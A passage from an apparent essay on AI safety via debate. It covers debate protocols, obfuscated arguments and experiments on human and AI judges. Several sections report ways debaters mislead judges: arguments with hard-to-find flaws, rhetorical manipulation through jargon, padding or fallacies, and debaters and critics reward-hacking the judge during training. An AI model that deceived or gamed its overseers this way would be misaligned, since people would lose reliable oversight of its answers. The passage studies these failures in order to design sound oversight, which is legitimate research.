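Walton's later work offers a possible reply. He first described the goal of persuasion dialogue as resolving a conflict of opinion, which makes any discussion that leaves the conflict unresolved a failure. But people often enjoy such discussions and feel that they understand the issue better afterwards. Forrai (2016) explains in *Clarifying our Ideas in Persuasion Dialogue* that Walton therefore changed the goal to resolving *or clarifying* the issue. The table of dialogue types in *Informal Logic* uses this wording.

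The change lets a defender of the second view treat understanding as part of persuasion, without using a criterion from explanation dialogue. A judge who picks a winner without seeing what the dispute depended on would miss something that persuasion dialogue can provide.

How much this helps depends on what becomes clearer, and to whom. Forrai distinguishes getting clear about one's own ideas from getting clear about an opponent's position or the point of disagreement. Walton was especially interested in commitments that people do not know they have. In one of his formal games, each player has a "dark-side" store of such commitments as well as the usual public one. If a player denies being committed to a statement in the dark-side store, the statement moves into the public store, where the opponent can use it.

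Walton designed this game for the people who are arguing, but a judge can have hidden commitments too. Suppose the lighthouse judge says she is leaning towards A but has no view on whether Ines read the letter. B could point out that the revenge story makes no sense unless Ines knew who the captain was. The judge would then see that she had been assuming that Ines knew, and B could argue against the assumption. This can happen only if the judge speaks during the debate, and a judge who reads a finished transcript has to find her hidden assumptions by herself.

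A transcript can still show the judge where the debaters disagree, as the lighthouse debate did with the unopened letter. Knowing this is a large part of being informed, and she can learn it even if neither debater was trying to explain anything to her.

But the new definition does not require this clarity. Forrai argues that getting clear about one's own ideas is a welcome side effect of persuasion dialogue, not a main goal. Even on Walton's wording, a dialogue can succeed by resolving the issue without clarifying it. If a verdict counts as resolving the issue, the debate in which A's confident tone swayed the judge was a success. A debate that gave the judge a clear view of the issue but no idea how to rule would also count as a success.

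A defender could replace "or" with "and", so that a debate would have to both resolve the issue and clarify it for the judge. That would rule out the case of the judge who was swayed by tone, but it would also make the judge's understanding a condition of success again, which is the main claim of the view that she is an explainee.

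## The view that a judge need not understand to rule well

On the third view, a judge can rule well without knowing why the winning answer is right, as long as the procedure makes false answers lose. Complexity theorists have studied such procedures since 1985, and in some of them the person being convinced learns only that the answer is right.

### Convinced without an explanation

In an interactive proof, a prover exchanges messages with a verifier to convince her that a statement is true. The prover is powerful but may lie, and the verifier is weak but follows the rules. A good protocol has two properties:

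- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no prover can convince her, whatever it does, except with a small, stated probability.

The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs with 30 points each are not isomorphic. There are about 2.7 × 10³² ways to match up their points, far too many for the verifier to try. Instead, she does the following:

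1. She tosses a coin in secret to pick one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles the labels on its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover tells her which graph she picked.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess, however much computing power it has. A false claim therefore survives k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for k = 20.

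After 20 correct answers, the verifier has good reason to believe that the graphs differ, but she can't name a difference between them. Each time, the prover only told her which graph she had picked, which she already knew. This would fail Walton's conditions for an explanation, because the prover never gives her a chain of reasoning from the structure of the graphs to the conclusion. Yet she has no reason to keep going until she understands. She could work out in advance when to stop, based on the risk of error she was willing to take.

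Cryptographers sometimes want a verifier to learn only that a statement is true. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover convinces her of this and conveys nothing else, so the proof necessarily fails Walton's transfer condition. For example, a person can prove that they hold a secret key without revealing it. The graph protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier follows the rules, because she could have written the whole transcript herself. A verifier who cheated by sending a third graph might learn which of the two original graphs it matched.

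The verifier's confidence is justified only because she knows that her coin was secret. If the prover could see it, a false claim would survive every round, and the transcript would look exactly like one for a true claim. On the third view, someone has to know that the procedure is sound, but that person need not be the judge or know anything about graphs.

### Why add a second debater?

With one prover and no human involved, interactive proofs cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length), however long it runs. But the proof of this result turns the computation into algebra and evaluates it at numbers other than 0 and 1. A person can answer yes or no to a question about a contract, but nobody can write her judgment as a formula and evaluate it at 7. Theorists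 therefore treat her as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings cannot be inspected. As Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*, the classical result fails for computations that consult an oracle, which led researchers to add a second prover.

Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that a debate between two provers can decide every problem in PSPACE with polynomially many turns and optimal play, even though the judge works only in polynomial time. Let H be the judge's decision, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. If only Alice speaks, and makes one statement x about question q, she can win when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, meaning that some statement satisfies the judge. If Bob may reply with y, she needs ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that some statement satisfies the judge whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all".

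The judge hears only one of the possible debates. If a debate had ten turns, with ten possible statements at each, there would be ten billion possible debates, and the full reason for the right answer would be spread over all of them. The one she hears is good evidence only because each debater would have chosen a better line of argument if there had been one. So she relies on arguments that nobody has put to her, which no explainee in Walton's sense could do.

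### How little the judge has to check

In the 2018 result, the honest debater may need an exponential amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, for an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice has drafted a long contract and claims that every passage is correct. She writes out all the steps of her argument, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays constant as the contract gets longer. Each debater may also question separate copies of the other, which cannot coordinate their answers.

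Real people disagree, so a second version lets the judge's answers vary by chance. In its example, Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning. She leaves one out and predicts that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability ¾. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to ¾. The honest side wins the debate with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate independently fewer than 700 times and taking the majority result would be enough to bring the risk of error below one in a million.

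A constant number of judgments can still be very large. In the simplest case, the published protocol takes 192 × 150² × log 100 samples of the disputed step, or about 20 million ratings. Those numbers were presumably chosen to simplify the proof rather than to minimize the ratings needed, but the theorem alone does not show that collecting enough ratings would be practical.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge must read. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that she has to inspect to decide every case correctly. If a circuit of s simple logical steps, called gates, computes f, then

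DQC(f) ≤ log₂(s) + 3.

Suppose Alice writes down the output of each of the s gates. Bob names one he says is wrong, which takes log₂(s) bits, and the judge then reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. With 2²⁰ gates, she reads 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long. More generally, for a question of length n, the judge can decide anything that debates of polynomial length can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n. She can't read many fewer, since a function that depends on all n bits of the question requires at least log₂(n).

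Those 23 bits could not contain the reasons for a million-step result. The judge can use them to rule correctly, but only under the assumptions in the table.

| Result | Debaters | Judge | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPACE (Irving and colleagues) | Unlimited computing power and optimal play | A polynomial-time algorithm that makes no mistakes | Polynomially many turns |
| Constant number of judgments (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*) | The honest side has limited power; both can predict human answers | Right about single steps, or right on average over many answers | A person could in principle check the whole written argument; if answers vary, small shifts in their probabilities must not change the result much |
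| Logarithmic number of bits (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Unlimited computing power | A fixed procedure that makes no mistakes | The transcript may be far longer than the part she reads |

### A flaw that neither side can find

In these protocols, Bob has to know which step is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this requirement often isn't met in practice. In their experiments, people debated physics questions before human judges. For every question they studied, a dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

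Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite that nobody is known to have factored. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, then splits the claim into two halves, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false but can't reliably say which without factoring the number. If the debaters keep splitting the claim, the judge will almost always end up checking a range with no factor in it and will find that the dishonest debater was right about that range.

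The honest debater also has an argument, a proof that a standard test for composite numbers works. The dishonest debater can likewise complain that some step in it must be wrong but it is hard to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would defeat debate, because the honest side could point out that a mistake in the proof should be much easier to find than a factor. The physics arguments contained no such clue. Honest arguments in physics were also long, with about 30 steps when less than half of the argument was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final step to favour the honest side.

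A general way to build such an argument is to pick a supporting claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues from that claim, then supports it in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected false premises to argue from. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false and the judge checks ten at random, she has a 1% chance of finding it.

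Explaining the steps better would not protect the judge, since she may already understand each one she sees. The procedure itself is no longer sound. The 2023 protocol avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out the argument in steps that a person could judge, but writing it out could take far too long for hard questions. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might be trustworthy only for arguments in which random checks would find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it fails only if many of its steps do.

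### Probabilities instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) replies by having Bob estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong. In the table, Alice falsely claims that a number N is prime. N is the product of two different primes, so it has exactly one factor between 2 and its square root. For simplicity, the debate is only two splits deep.

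| Step | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability for "yes" | Alice says that N is prime; Bob has run a test and says 0 |
| 2 | Alice says whether Bob's number is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims | "Too low"; she divides the range into ten intervals and says that none contains a factor |
| 3 | Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims | Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the one, so each is true with probability 0.9 |
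| 4 | A random draw from Bob's probabilities shows what they imply for the claim above; Alice gains if his earlier number was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other | Every draw contains one false subclaim, which agrees with Bob's 0, so Alice gains nothing |
| 5 | Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 | She picks an interval, calls 0.9 too low and splits it into ten; Bob gives each piece 0.99, and her average gain is again zero |
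| 6 | Alice picks a piece, and a human judgment replaces the random draw | She says 0.99 is too low; she gains 0.01 if the piece has no factor and loses 0.99 if it has |

If Alice cannot tell which pieces are free of factors, her expected gain in step 6 is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. If she can tell, a Bob with slightly more computing power could tell as well and would have set the probabilities for those pieces to 1. She would have done better to answer truthfully, because at the start she earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's opening probability matches her answer, and when that probability is 0, only "composite" earns it.

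Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because separate probabilities would contradict his opening number. Ten independent subclaims, each with probability 0.9, would all be true about 35% of the time, but his opening number implies that they never are.

Suppose that N is prime and Alice is honest, but Bob gives the same numbers. He is completely wrong about N but off by only 0.1 on each interval, so Alice has only small errors to expose. The protocol therefore works for her only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever every subclaim's probability is within ε of the truth, the conclusion's probability is within ρε. For ten subclaims that must all hold, ρ = 10. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, then ρ = 4, and if Bob denies the claim outright, he must be off by at least a quarter on some study. The reward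 for exposing Bob's errors grows by a factor of ρ each round to make up for the errors getting smaller.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice expects a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim, if her argument is ρ-stable and she can answer every subclaim. They also prove that against any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

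P(Alice is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin he can shrink by computing more. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, or about a billion for ten, so Alice can make only a few subclaims at a time. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

If the argument is unstable, Alice loses on average even when she is right. That protects the judge from accepting something false, but it works against mathematical proofs, because every step of a proof has to hold. Bob also answers with numbers instead of reasons, so he could not give his reply about the expedited passport service. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists bringing counterarguments back among its open problems.

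### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with weights that depend on how the subclaims combine, and the debate continues on that one.

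Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support a claim, when most do not. She must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one that does not support the claim. The protocol does not let her rely on a margin as narrow as 50 papers out of 99, because a single error could reverse that majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

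With d levels, one run catches a false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is one in 64, so 878 runs reduce the chance of missing it to one in a million. Checking everything would take up to 99³ = 970,299 judgments. As with the shuffled graphs, repeating a weak test makes it reliable, and Bob never needs to know where the flaw is. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, whereas the prover-estimator result holds only on average and for a Bob who adapts to Alice. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can work with substantially fewer than ρᵈ judgments.

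### What the judge still has to get right

The graph verifier checks each answer against a coin she tossed herself, but a debate judge has only her own opinion of the final question. These theorems define the correct answer to that question as the one she gives, so they still hold if she is wrong, and the debate reaches whatever false conclusion her answers imply.

Occasional random mistakes by the judge are manageable. Suppose the judge wrongly rules against an honest Alice once in every 1,000 final checks. Over 878 runs, Alice would lose at least once 58% of the time, which is bad if a single loss is enough to reject her answer. But an honest Alice would lose only about once on average and a dishonest Alice about 14 times, so allowing up to five losses would separate them well. Chen and colleagues show that even a single prover can be enough if changing a small fraction of the human answers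 would not change the result.

Asking the judge enough times can deal with random errors, but it does not help if she makes the same mistake every time. Irving (2025) separates these cases in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. A debate also has to be safe when people are systematically wrong.

The damage from a systematic error depends on who can choose the final question. Suppose a debate could end on any of 1,000 questions, and the judge is wrong about ten of them. If the question were picked at random, she would be wrong 1% of the time. A debater who knew the ten and could steer the debate to one of them might win every time. In prover-estimator debate, Alice picks the subclaim to pursue. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob picks it at random, but Alice writes the subclaims. If Alice can make every false subclaim lead to a final question the judge gets wrong,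 she will not lose, however many times the debate is run.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether deliberate rhetorical strategies can exploit such errors in human judges. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate left open whether debate can work with a judge who is wrong about a limited set of questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists "good human input" as one of debate's requirements, and even then relies on debate only where a single mistake has low stakes.

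On the third view, a judge can safely be ignorant of everything except the question she must answer, if the debaters and the rules meet the theorem's conditions. A judge who correctly checks one disputed clause of a 200-page contract may rule well without having read the rest. Another judge may misread the clause because Alice put a double negative in it, knowing that people misread double negatives. Explaining the rest of the contract to her would not correct that mistake.

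## Do judges' verdicts and confidence follow the truth?

A judge who misreads a double negative can be satisfied and wrong without anyone in the debate noticing. The three views differ over how much that matters. If debate is persuasion before a third party, she may rule once her confidence meets the standard of proof, so she needs to be right more often when she is more confident. If a sound procedure is enough, her confidence matters little, but false answers have to lose even when debaters look for her mistakes. If she is an explainee, Walton's warning about confidence without understanding applies, and we would expect a judge who merely feels sure to be wrong often. Experimenters can test these expectations with questions whose answers they know but the judges don't.

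### Two debaters against one adviser

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people 90 seconds to look at a long story, along with a debate of one or two turns about it. The debates did not significantly improve their answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used the same collection of questions a year later, but hid the story from judges and let them decide when to stop. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies with a person (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 did the arguing, the advantage disappeared, with judges right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

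*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes two studies from 2024 that suggest why results vary. Khan and colleagues again hid the text from the judges and found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges. A study led by Zachary Kenton also included tasks with nothing hidden, and on those tasks debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate may have helped largely because debaters supplied evidence that the judge could not see.

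In none of these experiments did the judge begin with a firm opinion about the answer. Two later ones recruited people who held one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analyses the judgments of 507 people on ten scientific topics, such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of organs. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement about a topic. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One group next read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while the other questioned a single copy, acting as a consultant, over three rounds. Both groups then answered the specific question again. In each group, roughly half had initially chosen the false general statement.

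*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each with three rounds, about claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In both set-ups, the judges could question the advisers, which were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

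| Experiment | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | Near-even odds, then 84% | Near-even odds, then 74% | The judge |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 41.3%, then 57.6% | 51.25%, then 48.75% | Fixed at three rounds |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% | Fixed at three rounds |

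The middle row is easier to interpret as counts. Of 92 people who read a debate, 19 moved from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 moved the other way. Of 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it. But the debate group's initial accuracy was about ten percentage points lower than the consultancy group's, and only 53 of the 92 ended with the right answer. If 92 people chose by tossing coins, at least 53 would be right about one time in eleven. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that debate corrected mistakes, but rather weak evidence that it left judges better than chance.

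The 15.2-point improvement that Rahman and colleagues report for judges with mainstream views is the difference in accuracy after debate and after consultancy (71.1% against 55.9%). These judges' accuracy rose by only 6.9 points from before the debate to after it, and much of debate's lead comes from consultancy making them less accurate. Among sceptics, debate led by 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

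### A lone adviser and a satisfied listener

Consultancy is the closest setup in this research to an explanation that ends when the listener says she is satisfied, but half the time the experimenters tell the consultant to argue for something false.

A consultancy's overall accuracy can mislead, because a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time. The counts in Rahman and colleagues let us look at true and false consultants separately. Judges ended on the consultant's side in 84% of sessions when it argued for the truth and in 63% when it argued for a falsehood, so they could tell true from false to some extent, but a false account still satisfied them in most sessions. Among judges who began with the right answer and met a consultant arguing for the wrong one, about half changed their minds.

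Judges' confidence was a poor sign of their accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, mean confidence rose from 57 to 73 among people who questioned a consultant, while their accuracy slipped. Among people who could only read a debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and their accuracy improved. The consultancy group could ask about whatever puzzled them, as Walton's explainee needs to do, but they still became more confident without becoming more accurate.

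These consultancies lasted a fixed three rounds, so it might be said that nobody let the listener finish. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* the judge could go on questioning, and on average she took 4.0 rounds with a human consultant, against 2.7 in a human debate. Dishonest human consultants still deceived judges 40% of the time. (GPT-4 managed it only 13% of the time, apparently because it was bad at defending false answers.)

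The judges' scores show what their confidence cost them. Ending the session at once with even odds would have earned −1, and judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most 0.20 of that. Someone who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have averaged

0.74 × log₂(0.74) + 0.26 × log₂(0.26) ≈ −0.83

before the penalty, so these judges were right fairly often but much too sure when they were wrong. In human debates, the average was −0.89 including the penalty.

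The researchers examined the wrong verdicts and found that in 52% of those from consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. She could ask about anything the consultant had said, but she did not know about the passage it had left out. An opponent who had read the story could quote that passage without being asked.

### What a confident verdict is worth

If confident judges were nearly always right, a designer could accept their verdicts and send the other cases to someone else. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests this approach on people who had read a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* also records the confidence of 369 people, who each read one debate about a detective story and chose between two suspects.

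| Experiment | Verdicts counted | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debates | All | 84% |
| | Confidence of at least 95% | 88% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | All | 61.3% |
| | Confidence of at least 75 out of 100 | 74.0% |
| | Confidence of at least 85 out of 100 | 75.0% |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | All | About 52% |
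| | Confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7 | Under 50% |

In the first two experiments, confidence is somewhat informative. The filter at 85 raises accuracy by almost 14 points, but it discards nearly three-quarters of the verdicts, and a quarter of those it keeps are still wrong. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 adds only one point. In the New York debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were wrong 12% of the time, whereas well-calibrated judges would have been wrong at most 5% of the time. Faulty or ambiguous questions may explain some of those errors, since the researchers estimated that they limited the best achievable accuracy to about 92.5%. Even so, a designer who set the standard of proof at 0.95 would not get an error rate of 5% or less.

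The detective judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy, probably because of the material they judged. For each story, the researchers had pitted the real culprit against the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed, and most of the debates contained deliberate manipulation. A confidence filter that works on ordinary debates may therefore fail on debates designed to mislead, where designers need it most.

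Rahman and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is clearly worse. After both, judges were most overconfident when their stated confidence was above 80%.

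Discussing a debate with other judges can also raise confidence without improving the verdict. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, small groups discussed the debate they had read. Among the 50 members who had started with the false general belief, mean confidence rose from 63 to 68 during the discussion, while accuracy stayed at 48%.

Voting did better than discussion. The researchers afterwards sorted judges of the same debate into groups of three, and the majority was right in 62.5% of groups, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. This is roughly what we would expect if the judges erred independently. If each judge is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 64.8% for p = 0.6. With about 230 independent judges, each right 60% of the time, the risk of a wrong majority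 would fall below one in a thousand.

That calculation assumes judges are right 60% of the time on every question, not just on average. In the detective experiment, only 29% of the judges who explained their verdicts were right about a story called *The Missing Briefcase*. The majority verdict of three such judges would be right about 20% of the time, and larger panels would do worse.

### A question the debate did not cover

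*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* includes a condition called cross-subtopic evaluation, in which judges read a debate about one subtopic and then answered a question about another subtopic of the same topic. This comes close to testing whether judges can use what they have learned on further questions, as informed judges should.

Suppose a participant believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. She reads a debate over whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research that failed. The researchers then ask her whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate has convinced her that supersonic airliners existed, she should choose the commercial flight.

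Before the debate, 50.56% of the 89 judges in this condition answered the first question correctly. Afterwards, 58.43% answered the second correctly, almost the same as the 57.6% among judges who were asked about the subtopic they had read about. This would be expected if the benefit carried over from one subtopic to another.

These results do not establish that the benefit carried over. The 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance. The questions before and after were different, and the later ones may have been easier. Comparing accuracy on the same questions before and after would have ruled this out. The near-equality with the other group is also inconclusive, because the interval for the difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better.

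Even a clearer result would not show whether judges had carried over the reasons given in the debate or only a general conclusion. The researchers wrote the statements so that each true one fits the true general belief about its topic, and told the debaters to argue in line with those beliefs. A judge who remembered only "supersonic airliners existed" could therefore answer the question about the accident without recalling any reason from the debate. To test whether she had understood the reasons, the second question would have to depend on one of them, such as why sonic booms led to a ban over land but not over the ocean.

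### Verdicts that follow style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests how easily a debater can exploit a judge's weaknesses. For each of four detective stories with known culprits, the researchers generated one plain debate in which two AI debaters gave three speeches each, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's later speeches and left the other side's unchanged. Each rewrite used one of four methods: keeping the argument anchored to the opening facts, adding words and supporting detail, using professional-sounding jargon, or relying on a logical fallacy. Including variants, there were 68 debates. Half of the manipulated ones favoured the culprit's accuser and half favoured the rival.

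Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but no single technique had a statistically significant effect, so the results do not establish a ranking.

The size of the effect depends on how the researchers chose the debates. They showed each manipulated version to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They regenerated the rest until every version passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary jargon or padding might do less. This is still a reasonable test for AI safety, since a debater in training would also keep techniques that worked. But the researchers told these debaters to use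 the techniques, so the experiment does not show that debaters would discover them on their own.

Only 30% of the judges who read a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had used the manipulation. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side (48% versus 63%), but they answered after ruling, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. They were no more accurate than the other judges. The manipulation helped the true side as often as the false one, so a judge who discounts it will sometimes reject the true side.

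Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But each story had a fixed order, and with only four stories we can't separate the advantage of speaking first from how guilty each suspect happened to look.

Many judges explained their verdicts. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. But the result changes when the stories are analyzed separately, so the overall figures don't establish that attending to the right kind of reason makes a judge more accurate.

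| Story | Right, citing physical evidence | Right, citing something else |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| The other two stories | 2 of 3 | 51 of 129 (40%) |

Judges cited physical evidence almost only in the two easier stories, and in one of those they did slightly worse when they cited it. The advantage of citing it comes from the necklace story, where marks in the carpet pointed to the thief and many of the mistaken judges were thinking about a colonel's large pockets. In that story, judges who picked out the relevant clue were right much more often. Looking for physical evidence is not a general remedy, though, and judges who cited it still chose the manipulated side 69% of the time.

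### When the judge is also an AI

Designers could run far more debates if AI judges could replace people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives mixed results for eight models released in 2024 and 2025. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite significant) and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The other proprietary models hardly changed.

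The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards the belief it was given, with accuracy rising from 91.4% to 93.4% for a true belief and falling from 13.1% to 8.1% for a false one. This is hard to interpret because each model had instructions both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave good reasons. Rahman and colleagues had better results with GPT-4o judges that imitated the people in their study. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters knew whom the judge was imitating, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

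*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives the most specific account of when debate helps an AI judge. One model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges the solution. The judge sees the whole problem, so the critic has no hidden text to reveal. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two.

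In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and the judge checked less once a critic was present. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, reached 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts by independent checking in consultancies, but only 16% to 31% in debates, where it summarised the disagreement instead of working through the problem. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions were missing from the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

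Further rounds added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For problems like these, a judge could stop after one good critique with little loss. This does not carry over easily to a dispute like the one about the passport, where the reply supplies a fact she could not have worked out from the question.

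### Training against the judge

Training a debater on verdicts rewards whatever satisfies the judge. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Kenton and colleagues measured reward hacking by training a model on mathematics problems and checking its answers against a key hidden from both the model and the judge.

They first trained the model without a critic, rewarding it whenever a weaker judge accepted its solution. As training went on, the judge accepted more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. If acceptance counts as satisfaction, the judge was satisfied more often even as its verdicts became less accurate.

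With a critic arguing against each solution, the match between the judge's verdicts and the answer key held steady for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key itself. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The gain at the peak is only two points. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. They also found that an even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but that letting the first player answer the critic made up for this. A rebuttal that changes few verdicts at the time may still affect what the players learn.

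The critic can hack the judge too. Kenton and colleagues set a word limit because critics wrote long critiques, similar to the padding in the detective debates, and they suspect that debate training leads to hacking the judge by default unless designers restrict the players. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, the first player's solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. For the third view, this means that the judge's errors can change during training, so a low error rate beforehand is weak evidence about the errors that debaters will have found by the end.

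### If satisfaction ended the debate

None of the fixed-length experiments shows what happens when a judge stops because she is satisfied. Readers of the detective debates could not rule until they had marked every speech as read. The participants in the other two experiments with human judges went through three rounds and rated their confidence only before and after. Some may have been ready to rule after the first round, but nobody recorded whether they were.

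*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* comes closer to filling this gap because its judges chose when to stop, but it has no comparison group with a fixed length, since judges ended the session in all four conditions. They also lost points for continuing, so some may have stopped while they still had doubts. Comparing them with the judges in Parrish and colleagues' short debates would not help much, because those judges could see the story and could not question the debaters. Many of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, but judges may also have stopped after one round in debates they got right.

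The New York judges reported their probabilities on every turn. Across all turns in human debates, they tended to be underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. A rule that ended the debate at 90% would stop the judges in the range where their confidence was least reliable.

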